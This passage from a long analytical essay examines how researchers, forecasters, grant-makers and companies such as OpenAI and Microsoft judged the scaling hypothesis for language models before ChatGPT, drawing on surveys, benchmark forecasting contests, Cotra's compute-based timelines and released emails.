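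Other answers show that many respondents held a position in between. Since 57% called recent large-scale models significant steps toward AGI and only 17% accepted the scaling statement, roughly 40% or more must have thought that scaling had brought real progress but would not be enough. Similarly, 83% rejected the scaling statement but only 50% thought that linguistic theory would be necessary, so at least 33% expected that the field would need something new but did not expect it to come from linguistics.

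The 72% who thought the field focused too much on scale were judging how it should spend its effort, not predicting what larger models would do. They were also more likely to think that private companies had too much influence (a correlation of 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement) and to worry about the carbon footprint of training (0.38). An academic who fully accepted Claim 3 might still have thought the focus on scale was excessive, because no university could afford to train a model the size of PaLM.

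The field mostly rejected the strong claim and resented the emphasis on scale, but 27% of respondents expected the most influential advances of the next ten years to come from hardware and data scaling. This was the second most common answer, behind new ways of formulating problems and designing tasks (33%) and ahead of better algorithms (19%). Respondents had predicted that scaling would be the most common answer.

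### Why they overestimated support for scaling

Respondents expected 47% of their colleagues to agree with the scaling statement, but only 17% did. This 30-point gap was the largest in the survey. Part of it may come from guesswork, since Michael and colleagues point out that people who have no idea what others in their field think tend to guess near 50%, and so overestimate support for any unpopular view. For example, 30% of respondents expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years, while the average guess was that 38% would expect this.

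A straight line fitted to the actual and guessed percentages for the other 31 statements gives an estimate of how much of the gap this explains. It predicts an average guess of about 30% for a view that 17% hold. The actual average guess was 47%, so a little over half of the gap seems specific to scaling. The estimate is rough, because no other statement had such low support. But the guesses about linguistic theory and built-in assumptions also suggest that respondents overestimated support for scaling. About half of respondents thought each would be necessary, while the average guesses were 38% and 37%. Drift toward 50% can't explain those errors, because the guesses were further from 50% than the actual figures.

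The sample could also have exaggerated the gap. Respondents were guessing the views of the whole target group, so their guesses were more accurate than they look if that group supported scaling more than they did. University researchers were probably overrepresented, which may have lowered the measured support for scaling. But Americans were also overrepresented, which may have raised it. Among Americans, 61% said that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, and people who held that view also tended to support scaling. These biases seem unlikely to have lowered the measured support from anywhere near 47% to 17%.

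A more likely explanation is that believers in scaling were easier to hear. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022. In May, after the release of Gato, Nando de Freitas of DeepMind tweeted "The Game is Over!" and said that it was now all about scale. Researchers who disagreed usually had no new model to announce. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter, so many of them had probably seen arguments of this kind. Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately reject a view but think that most of the others accept it.

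Even before ChatGPT existed, researchers overestimated support for the strong claim almost threefold. Hindsight bias is therefore not the only possible explanation when a language researcher says today that "by 2022 everyone believed in scaling." The researcher may accurately remember a mistaken impression. Asking more people what their colleagues believed would not correct the error, because they would tend to err in the same direction.

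More confident respondents did not guess more accurately either. The 5% who were completely confident in their guesses were off by an average of 20.9 points, while those who were only slightly confident were off by 18.5. Branwen remarked in May 2022 that scaling was still a minority paradigm, and his description was closer to the survey result than the respondents' average guess.

These figures are also inconsistent with the claim that nobody believed in scaling. About one respondent in six accepted a very strong version of the idea, and more than half saw large models as real progress toward AGI. Respondents' average guess of how many colleagues held the view about AGI was exactly right, but they misjudged how many thought that scaling alone would be enough.

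### The 2025 AAAI survey

Michael and colleagues noted in the July 2023 version of their paper that opinions might have changed since the release of GPT-4. The best-known later survey doesn't show whether they did. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a March 2025 report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). Of the 475 responses, 67% came from academia and 19% from corporate research, and 53% came from North America. According to The Decoder, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

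The difference between this 76% and the 83% who rejected the scaling statement in 2022 does not show that skepticism declined, because the questions differed. The AAAI question was about AGI, while the earlier one was about language problems. Someone could expect scaling to solve every important language problem and still doubt that it would produce a machine able to learn any job. "Current approaches" had also come to include much more by 2025, such as models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. And the 2022 respondents only had to agree or disagree, while the AAAI respondents judged how likely an outcome was. A person who put the chance at 30% could reasonably have called it "unlikely".

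The two groups of researchers also differed. AAAI's members include many people who work on logic, planning and other methods that do not rely on neural networks. Among those who answered AAAI's questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. People could choose which topics to answer questions on, and slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, so the results on any one topic may not represent all 475 respondents.

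Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun's view that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). But the question covered every current approach, so the 76% were rejecting a broader claim than LeCun was. The AAAI survey came too late to show what anyone expected before ChatGPT. Claim 5 was still unpopular among these researchers more than two years after ChatGPT's release, so when people in the field call the success of scaling obvious, most of them probably mean one of the weaker claims.

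## Numerical forecasts made before the results

A forecast with a probability and a date is easier to check than one that says "unlikely", because people can decide what "unlikely" meant after they know the outcome. If someone gives a 5% chance that a model will score above 20% on a certain test by 30 June 2022, anyone can look up the best score on that day and score the forecast. One common scoring rule is calculated like a language model's loss, so it most heavily penalizes people who gave the actual outcome a very low probability. Branwen's predictions of May 2022 didn't include probabilities, so we can't score them this way.

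Even numerical forecasts leave some freedom, because someone has to choose the questions and the scoring method. Metaculus's *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* recommends choosing the method in advance. Someone who already knows the results can usually find a method that gives the answer they prefer.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, announced a contest to predict the best scores on four AI benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. He ran it through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Its forecasters were mostly generalists, more used to geopolitics than to machine learning, and between 60 and 70 of them took part. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 spread over the four years, or about $20 per person for each forecast.

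Steinhardt's research group had helped create the two benchmarks that tested language models. MATH consists of problems from competitions for strong high-school students. In one problem, the model has to work out, without a list of options, how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose from a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. The answer is seven (six pairs of different colours, plus two yellows). Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, according to a 2023 article by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper in Planned Obsolescence.

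MMLU, the multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, mainly tests knowledge. In one physics question, a ball dropped from rest accelerates downward at 9.8 m/s², and the test-taker must give its acceleration just after someone throws it downward instead, ignoring air resistance. The answer is still 9.8 m/s². One of the other two benchmarks tested whether a program could recognise actions in short videos, and the other tested whether it could classify small images that an attacker had altered to mislead it.

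| Benchmark | Forecast for 30 June 2022 | Best actual score | Within the forecasters' 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | No |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | No |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | Yes |
| Misleading images | 70.4% | 66.6% | Yes |

The best MATH score when the contest opened was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to nearly double in the first year, then reach 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Models came within two points of the 2025 forecast in 2022. On MMLU, DeepMind's Gopher had passed the June 2022 forecast by December 2021.

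Steinhardt had thought the forecasts for MATH were too high. In 2021 he wrote that he would be pretty impressed by a system that solved more than half of the problems. The crowd's trend pointed to 80% by about 2028, which he said "still just seems wild to me." He gave no figures of his own that year, so the exact size of his error is unknown. He had the impression that most machine learning researchers expected even slower progress than he did, and at least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless dataset because it was so far beyond what models could do.

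### How surprising was 50%?

Cotra and Piper report that the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. If this means a probability of 5%, and their uncertainty followed a bell curve centred on 12.7%, then the standard deviation was about 4.4 percentage points and the actual score was about 8.5 standard deviations above the forecast. The chance of a score that high would be less than one in ten million billion. Nobody should be that confident about a new benchmark, so this calculation mostly shows that a bell curve poorly describes what anyone knew.

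Without assuming a particular curve, we can estimate the highest probability the forecasters could have given to the view that language models were about to become good at competition mathematics. Suppose that, if this view were right, a score above 20% by June 2022 was as likely as not. The forecasters would then have had to give such a score at least half the probability they gave the view. We assumed they gave such scores at most 5%, so they gave the view at most 10%. If "extremely unlikely" meant 1%, they gave it at most 2%.

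But this view differs from the scaling hypothesis. A person could accept Claim 1 (gains) and Claim 2 (regularity) and still make a very low forecast for MATH. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did roughly that in the paper that introduced the benchmark. They found that making GPT-2 about 15 times larger raised its score only from 5.4% to 6.9%. They extended this trend and calculated that a model would need around 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40%, so they concluded that substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just scale. The contest is therefore good evidence that few forecasters expected Claim 3 (breadth) to extend to mathematics soon, but it provides little evidence about whether they expected loss to keep falling.

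The forecasters' range was still too narrow for a benchmark on which researchers had tried so few methods. The best score on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's introduction.

Some of the narrowness came from Hypermind's software, which capped the width of the ranges people could enter on some questions. Eli Lifland, a participant with a good forecasting record who was more pessimistic than the crowd, complained about this at the time. He later thought that without the cap, his range might have included the MMLU result but very probably not the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026, with no limit on the range. Models reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early, so low pay and bad software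 explain only part of the error.

### How Google's Minerva did it

The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google announced on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. If Google had announced it a day later, the official result would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would have scored better, but their forecasts for 2023 and 2024 would still have been too low, because Minerva had already beaten those too.

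Minerva was a version of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model, trained further on 26 billion tokens of scientific and mathematical text. PaLM scored about 9% on MATH, and the extra training raised this to about 34%. Google then had the model write many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer, which raised the score to 50%.

The forecasters' main mistake about MATH was therefore to underestimate what could be done with an existing large model. Size did matter with Google's procedure, since versions of Minerva with 8 billion, 62 billion and 540 billion parameters scored about 25%, 43% and 50%. But even the smallest, with less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, beat the level that forecasters had considered extremely unlikely. Google kept the same network design, so the extra text could count as more scaling, but anyone predicting these scores in 2021 would still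 have needed to guess that a fairly modest amount of the right text would help so much.

The forecasting error on MMLU had more to do with scaling. GPT-3 had scored 44%. Gopher, with 60% more parameters, raised the record to 60%, and Chinchilla's score then became the result used to judge the forecasts. Neither Gopher nor Chinchilla received special training for the exam.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt responded with his own forecasts in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, based on an hour's discussion with his research group. One of the group's calculations used only scores that were already public. Minerva averaged 75% on MMLU's 19 science and mathematics subjects, while Chinchilla averaged 54.9%. Using Minerva for those subjects and Chinchilla for the other 38 would raise the overall score by 20.1 × 19/57, or 6.7 points, to 74.2%. Hypermind's median forecast for a year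 later was 72.5%, lower than the two existing models' combined score.

Steinhardt's median forecast for MMLU was about 83%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, which was well within his range and far outside Hypermind's. On MATH, he expected a little over 70% and Hypermind's forecasters expected 64.1%. The best result by June 2023 was 69.6%. Metaculus forecasters made predictions close to his and were slightly more accurate.

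He also checked the reasons behind his forecasts, which is rarer. He had expected most of the improvement on MMLU to come from scaling up, and it did. For MATH, he estimated afterwards that about 11 of the roughly 18 points of improvement came from GPT-4's larger size, additional training data and better balance between the two. He attributed another 8 to training on step-by-step solutions, and estimated that a smaller amount of specialised mathematical text lowered the score by about a point. Although he was a specialist and had just spent an hour thinking about the next year of progress, he admitted he had forgotten that scaling up would mean more data as well as more parameters.

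Forecasters have had mixed success with AI since then. For 2025, the median forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* were mostly close. They predicted a top score of 40% on a very difficult mathematics benchmark, where the best model scored 40.7%, but only 62% on a cybersecurity benchmark, where the best model scored 82%. Forecasters also had no long record of expecting too little from AI before Steinhardt's contest. Open Philanthropy (2023) cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions about AI, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected too much. The large misses of 2022 were mostly about language models, so they do not show that forecasters generally underestimated progress in AI.

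### Superforecasters and experts

A larger test began in June 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters (generalists with excellent records in earlier contests) and 89 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The experts came from several fields because the questions covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages over four months, with incentives for participants to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT came out.

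By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a high-school contest with six very difficult problems, and AI systems first reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025.

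| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four questions were closely related, since better language models would help with all of them. The chance each group's forecasts gave to all four results together therefore lies somewhere between two limits. The lower limit comes from multiplying the probabilities as if the questions were independent, and is about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts. The upper limit is the probability of the least likely result, 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, since all four can't be more likely than any one of them. The experts did better by either measure, though four related questions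 are a small test.

This partly answers the objection that the forecasters in Steinhardt's contest were not specialists. Knowledge of the field helped, but the experts were still surprised. Their error on the three benchmarks was mild, because events given a 25% chance should happen about a quarter of the time. The experts may have done better than the superforecasters partly because they followed the news. In the first stage, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%, although Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were entering their forecasts. They later raised their estimates.

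Both groups were too optimistic about the cost of green hydrogen, so their doubts about AI did not come from a general pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost in 2024 was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

Their worst error about scaling was underestimating how much companies would spend on it. Cotra and Piper report that both groups expected the most expensive training run in 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, while the tournament was still going on, and Sam Altman later said that it had cost more than $100 million. The participants could not have known this, but they were forecasting eight years ahead in an industry whose training budgets had been growing quickly. They evidently did not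 expect companies to act on Claim 4 (investment), whether or not they thought that companies should. The experts lowered their forecast from a much higher figure after talking to the others, but Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's mind on the tournament's larger questions.

Cotra, by contrast, overestimated the cost of training. She wrote in 2023 that the largest training run would probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing costs of the largest runs at about half that.

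### Cotra's timeline

Cotra had worked on the question for longer than most of the tournament's participants. Between May 2019 and July 2020, as a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, she wrote a report on when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method made computing power the centre of the forecast:

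1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a system, using several comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of a human brain.
2. Estimate how quickly the largest training runs will grow, from what developers will spend and how fast computing gets cheaper.
3. Add progress in algorithms, which reduces the compute needed for the same result.
4. Find the date when the available compute reaches the amount required, and weigh the different comparisons against one another.

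Cotra's draft report appeared in September 2020. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives its results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra assumed that a large enough training run would eventually be sufficient, which is close to Claim 5 (sufficiency), but she still put the 50% date about thirty years away.

In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), Scott Alexander found that Cotra's forecast had been roughly right about the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices, but had badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She assumed that better algorithms would make each unit of compute about 30% more productive every year. The research group Epoch AI later estimated the increase at about 200%. By Alexander's account, this and some smaller errors made the model's effective compute (the amount of computing adjusted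 for better algorithms) grow 3.6-fold a year, while the real increase was 10.7-fold. Effective compute takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold at the first rate and 12 at the second.

Her estimate for algorithms came mainly from one study of image networks, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress because transformative AI would be a harder target. She wrote that this was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. The best-known forecast based on computing power predicted too late a date largely because it underestimated the gains from new techniques.

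*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* gives a different diagnosis from Alexander's. It argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute such an AI would need, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. No such AI exists yet, so nobody can measure that amount or judge the accuracy of her predicted date.

The superforecasters were far more doubtful than Cotra about what compute could do. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* put their forecasts for quantities such as the price of computing into her model, which gave a chance of about 35% that transformative AI would arrive by 2070. When the tournament's organisers asked the superforecasters directly, their median answer was 3.75%. Their expectations about hardware and budgets can't explain a difference that large, because the model's estimate already used them. They must have doubted that so much compute would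 be enough for transformative AI, or have given little weight to this way of estimating the date.

In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (August 2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought an AI able to do most of the work of AI research would be enough, because it would speed up everything else. Benchmarks had also improved faster than forecasters had expected. Chinchilla pushed her forecast later, by a smaller amount. Her method set the model's size by comparison with the brain, and Hoffmann and colleagues had shown that a model of a given size should be trained on more data than she had assumed.

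She was also surprised that companies had not turned language models into products sooner. She had in mind assistants that could write emails and do simple shopping, and programming tools that people were more excited about. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than four months later.

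## Grants, peer review and company investment

People who decided what to fund or publish had more at stake than forecasters did. But they usually decided for several reasons, and the reasons they wrote down often had little to do with scaling.

### Public and charitable money

Canada funded Hinton for about 25 years before AlexNet. NSERC, the country's science funding council, gave him his first grant for neural networks in 1986 and supported his research until 2017. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute, made him a fellow in 1987, when most researchers were skeptical of neural networks (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). In 2004, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded CIFAR to start a programme on neural computation, which Hinton led for ten years (Sandusky, 2024).

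They proposed to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and then build machines that learn in a similar way. The programme's early members included Yann LeCun, Max Welling and Nando de Freitas, who later took very different positions on scaling, so membership evidently did not commit anyone to a particular view of it.

The sums were also small. When NSERC gave Hinton its highest honour in 2010, the prize came with $1 million for five years of research, and he told IT World Canada that he felt he had won the lottery. That $200,000 a year would not have bought a large computer, but his students trained AlexNet without one, on two graphics cards made for video games. Canada was paying for a few good researchers to pursue neural networks, which it could do without accepting even Claim 1 (gains).

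AlexNet learned from photographs in ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's team began at Princeton. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the team was hardly thinking about neural networks, and Li's friends and colleagues were skeptical of the project. Li told the news site Quartz in 2017 that she had won none of the federal grants she applied for. This is a recollection, and without the reviewers' comments we can't tell whether they doubted the value of more data or disliked something else about the proposals.

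The largest public programme of the period was for a different approach. In September 2018 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, announced "AI Next", a plan to spend more than $2 billion on what it called the third wave of AI, machines that would understand context and explain their reasoning. DARPA described the first wave as rules that experts wrote by hand, and the second as statistical learning, including deep learning. The planned budget was about 400 times the estimated cost of training GPT-3.

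DARPA did not accept Claim 5 (sufficiency) for the methods of 2018. But its job is to fund research that companies would not do on their own, so an official who was sure that Google would keep building larger networks could have supported AI Next for that reason.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra later wrote her forecast, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, a laboratory that came to be associated with scaling. The foundation expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership itself, which gave it a chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and Holden Karnofsky, who headed the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. A donor who wants to influence safety only needs to think that OpenAI might one day build something dangerous. Still, the grant was large for OpenAI, which says that as a non-profit it raised less than $45 million from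 Elon Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else.

### Peer review

Conference reviewers judge whether a paper adds something new, so they can reject one even if they believe its results. This seems to have happened to the RoBERTa paper. In July 2019 researchers at Facebook and the University of Washington took Google's language model BERT, left its design almost unchanged, and trained it for longer on about ten times as much text. The resulting model set new records on several standard tests. ICLR, one of the main deep learning conferences, rejected the paper for its 2020 meeting, mainly because reviewers saw little novelty in it.

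These reviewers had not concluded that scaling fails. If anything, a reviewer who objects that training a known model on more text is not a new idea has accepted Claim 1 and finds it dull, much as nostalgebraist did with GPT-3. The conference was also open to the subject, since it accepted Rosenfeld and colleagues' paper, which directly supports Claim 2 (regularity), for the same meeting.

ICLR's earlier rejection of word2vec is harder to explain. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google submitted the paper in 2013. It described a method for turning each word into a list of numbers so that words with similar meanings get similar lists. They had made the network very simple so that it could train on billions of words. ICLR left the paper out of the main programme, and they presented it at the workshop instead. Ten years later, after it had become one of the most cited papers in the field, Mikolov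 recalled that the conference had accepted about 70% of submissions in 2013.

Even so, one rejection is weak evidence. ICLR accepted only about 27% of the papers submitted for 2020, and reviewers are inconsistent. In 2014 the organisers of another major conference, NIPS, sent 166 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. More than half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other.

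Suppose that reviewers who believed in scaling would have rejected a paper like RoBERTa 50% of the time, and that reviewers who didn't believe in it would have rejected it 80% of the time. A rejection would then raise the odds that the reviewers were disbelievers by a factor of only 1.6. If the probability was 50% before the rejection, it would be about 62% after it.

Several important scaling papers never appeared at a conference. Hestness and colleagues' 2017 paper on power laws, Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 paper on scaling laws and DeepMind's report on Gopher all remained preprints, and OpenAI posted its papers on GPT-1 and GPT-2 on its website. This is not evidence that reviewers rejected them, because companies do not depend on publications as universities do. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, wrote to Musk in January 2018, "We don't encourage paper writing." The GPT-3 and Chinchilla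 papers did go through review at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS), and both won awards there.

### What OpenAI's founders wrote about compute

OpenAI's founders discussed money and computing power in private from the beginning, and Musk's lawsuit against the company has made many of their emails public. OpenAI (2024) published some in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, and *OpenAI Email Archives*, a compilation on LessWrong, combines them with the court exhibits. Both sides chose emails to support their arguments about who should control OpenAI. The remarks about scaling are mostly incidental to that dispute, so neither side had much reason to choose ones that made the founders look far-sighted. However, many relevant emails probably remain unreleased.

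The earliest argument for a large budget was about appearances. In November 2015, when Brockman and Sam Altman planned to raise $100 million, Musk told them to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending".

Three months later Sutskever wrote to Musk, "We can't build AI today because we lack key ideas." He added that computers might also be too slow, but that nobody could tell. He thought large clusters were worth having but said they "play a less important role" than top people. In 2014 he had used the word "guaranteed" about tasks with labelled answers, and he evidently did not extend that confidence to general intelligence.

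By June 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about clusters. He told Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Until recently, a laboratory with many machines could only use them to run more experiments at once, which he thought was not much of an advantage. Several groups had since learned how to combine hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs) on a single experiment, so an experiment could be a hundred times larger and take no longer. So in 2015 even someone convinced of Claim 4 (investment) would have had trouble spending the money on one training run.

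In July, two and a half years before the scaling laws, Sutskever set out all of Claim 4 in an email called "The business of building AGI". He compared AI to particle physics, where no amount of cleverness can make up for an accelerator that is too small. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, at an initial cost of about $12 million. He thought OpenAI would have to increase its spending exponentially every year, but could ultimately build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware.

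OpenAI now says it realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute and billions of dollars a year. The emails largely support this, which is unusual for such recollections. But Sutskever thought in 2017 that AGI would also need several key ideas that were still missing, such as how to build a system that is curious or one that can handle unfamiliar situations. He expected researchers to find them once they had fast enough hardware.

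He also expected the breakthrough to come from games. In the June email he called self-play, in which copies of a program compete with one another, "a key path to AGI", because each improvement in one copy gives the others a harder opponent. In January 2018 Brockman still described self-play as the company's credible path. Neither mentioned training a network to predict text, so the emails are no evidence that OpenAI's founders privately held Claim 3 (breadth) before GPT-1.

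The July email also includes forecasts with a deadline of three years.

| Sutskever's forecast, July 2017 | Position by July 2020 |
|---|---|
| Robotics "completely solved" | Wrong, and still wrong in 2026 |
| AI proves a long-standing unproven theorem | Wrong; AI systems did this several years later |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | Wrong; AI reached the top level in about 2025 |
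| Convincing chatbots, though none that pass the Turing test | Partly right |

Sutskever was even more wrong about hardware. He expected it to become ten times faster every year for four or five years, an improvement of at least 10,000 times, but Nvidia's best processor of 2022 was only about eight times as fast at this kind of work as its best of 2017. The models grew anyway because companies bought far more processors than he had expected to need. He was right that larger experiments would bring large gains, but part of his reasoning was wrong, and a skeptic would have been right to doubt his hardware forecast.

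In 2012 Andrej Karpathy thought AI was really far away, but by 2018 he had come much closer to Claim 5. That January, while running AI at Tesla, he told Musk that he strongly suspected computing power was necessary "(and possibly even sufficient)" for AGI. He pointed out that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s. From this he concluded that OpenAI could not compete. DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting compute. He thought OpenAI's best hope was to attach itself to Tesla, which could pay for research by selling self-driving cars.

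Musk agreed. In December 2018, after leaving OpenAI's board, he put its chance of being relevant next to Google at "0%. Not 1%" without a dramatic change, and said that it needed billions of dollars a year immediately. OpenAI announced GPT-2 less than two months later and GPT-3 fifteen months after that, while spending far less than billions a year. Musk and Karpathy both took the importance of compute more seriously than almost anyone else in this period, and this led them to doubt OpenAI's prospects shortly before it demonstrated that importance. Both also worked for Tesla, which would have gained from the merger.

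Language came up in the emails only as OpenAI's results improved. On 17 December 2018 Altman sent Musk an update that put language third, after the Dota games and the robot hand, although he must have known about GPT-2 by then. He wrote that OpenAI was making fast progress on language, and hoped that within a year it would be able to generate short stories and build a good dialogue bot.

### Microsoft says no, then invests a billion dollars

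Musk's lawsuit also produced a rare record of how a large company decided whether to pay for scale. Microsoft began supporting OpenAI in 2016, when it agreed to provide $60 million of computing on its cloud service, Azure, for $10 million. GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 of the court documents, quotes an internal presentation on the benefits Microsoft wanted from the deal, which were to take a famous customer from Amazon, draw attention to its new GPU service and attract developers. None of these benefits depended on whether OpenAI's research succeeded.

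OpenAI used up the discounted computing about twice as fast as Microsoft had planned. In August 2017 its program beat leading professionals at a one-on-one version of Dota 2, and Altman then asked Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, for much more computing. He wanted to train a team of five programs, and predicted "the most impressive thing yet in the history of AI". The training would take about $300 million of computing at list prices, and OpenAI could pay for only a small part of it.

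PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* quotes the discussion that followed. Jason Zander, who ran Azure, was in favour if the loss was small enough to count as a marketing expense. His team then found that Microsoft would lose about $150 million, and he called the deal a "non-starter". Windows Central's *Microsoft feared that OpenAI might jump to Amazon and badmouth Azure* quotes him as saying that Azure would need at least $500 million in extra revenue as a direct result. Altman then proposed a smaller plan involving the Xbox division, which liked the idea but would not pay the $35 million to $50 million needed. OpenAI took the Dota project to Google.

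This episode is weak evidence that Microsoft failed to see the value of scaling, because Altman was asking for help with a video game. A Microsoft executive who fully accepted Claim 3 could still have said no, since the claim is about models that learn from text, and the transformer was two months old. The company's marketing staff also disliked the project because they didn't want Microsoft to promote machines that beat humans.

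OpenAI was still a non-profit, and under the terms Microsoft would have received no shares and no rights to its technology. Since Microsoft stood to gain very little even if OpenAI succeeded, we can't infer from its refusal to lose $150 million how likely it thought success was. If it had stood to gain $10 billion, the same refusal would have implied that it put the chance below 1.5%.

Microsoft executives discussed OpenAI's prospects in January 2018. Musk had been telling people that OpenAI was on the verge of a big breakthrough in AGI. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical", and Harry Shum, who led its AI research, had seen no sign of one when he visited OpenAI a year earlier. They were right that no breakthrough was imminent. Nadella observed that OpenAI was pushing AI further than any of Microsoft's own teams, but he couldn't tell what research it was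 doing or how Microsoft would benefit. In the messages now public, nobody argues that making networks larger would stop improving them.

They continued mainly because they feared what OpenAI might do if it left. *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that Zander's worst case was OpenAI moving to Amazon and then producing a big innovation there. Scott worried that it would complain about Azure as it left.

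Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he wrote to Nadella and Bill Gates. In the email, which the court released as *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), he recalled that he had been highly dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing over "the most impressive game-playing stunt". "That was a mistake," he wrote. The laboratories had since used the computing systems they built for games to train language models that Microsoft could not easily copy.

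His example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters. Although Google had published the design, Microsoft needed about six months to train its own version because its systems were not good enough. In the meantime, Google had started using BERT in its search engine, and one measure of how well the engine answered questions had risen by ten percentage points. Scott judged that Microsoft was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale".

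Nadella forwarded this to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a very good explanation of "why I want us to do this". Later that month Scott and Hood asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment in OpenAI. According to GeekWire's report on Scott's testimony in 2026, they argued in their memo that building a rival programme from scratch would be slow and risky. They also argued that Azure needed a customer demanding enough to show Microsoft what kind of computers to build, as Google's researchers did for Google. Microsoft announced the investment in July.

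Nadella gave a somewhat different reason in his later deposition. He said he and Scott had concluded that OpenAI's work on transformers and large language models was more promising than other approaches. This is close to Claim 3, while the 2019 email is mostly about catching up with Google. Both accounts can be true, because language models are the reason for worry in the email, and most of its four pages are blacked out in the public copy. But the email deserves more weight, because Nadella testified after ChatGPT had made language models look like the obvious investment.

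The offer had also improved between 2018 and 2019. Microsoft received exclusive rights to provide OpenAI's cloud computing, a licence to its technology, a share of future profits and a say in major decisions in return for its billion dollars. OpenAI would spend much of the money on Azure. Hood expected that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from Azure than from its share of the profits. Scott and Nadella may have changed their minds about language models, but they could also have accepted this deal in 2017, with the views they held then.

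A billion dollars was not a large bet for Microsoft either. The company earned about $39 billion in the year to June 2019, so the investment was roughly nine days of profit. A 1% chance of a success worth $100 billion would have been enough to justify the cost. Gates and Nadella both thought that Microsoft needed to catch up, but Gates opposed the deal and, according to Nadella, wanted the company to build the same abilities itself.

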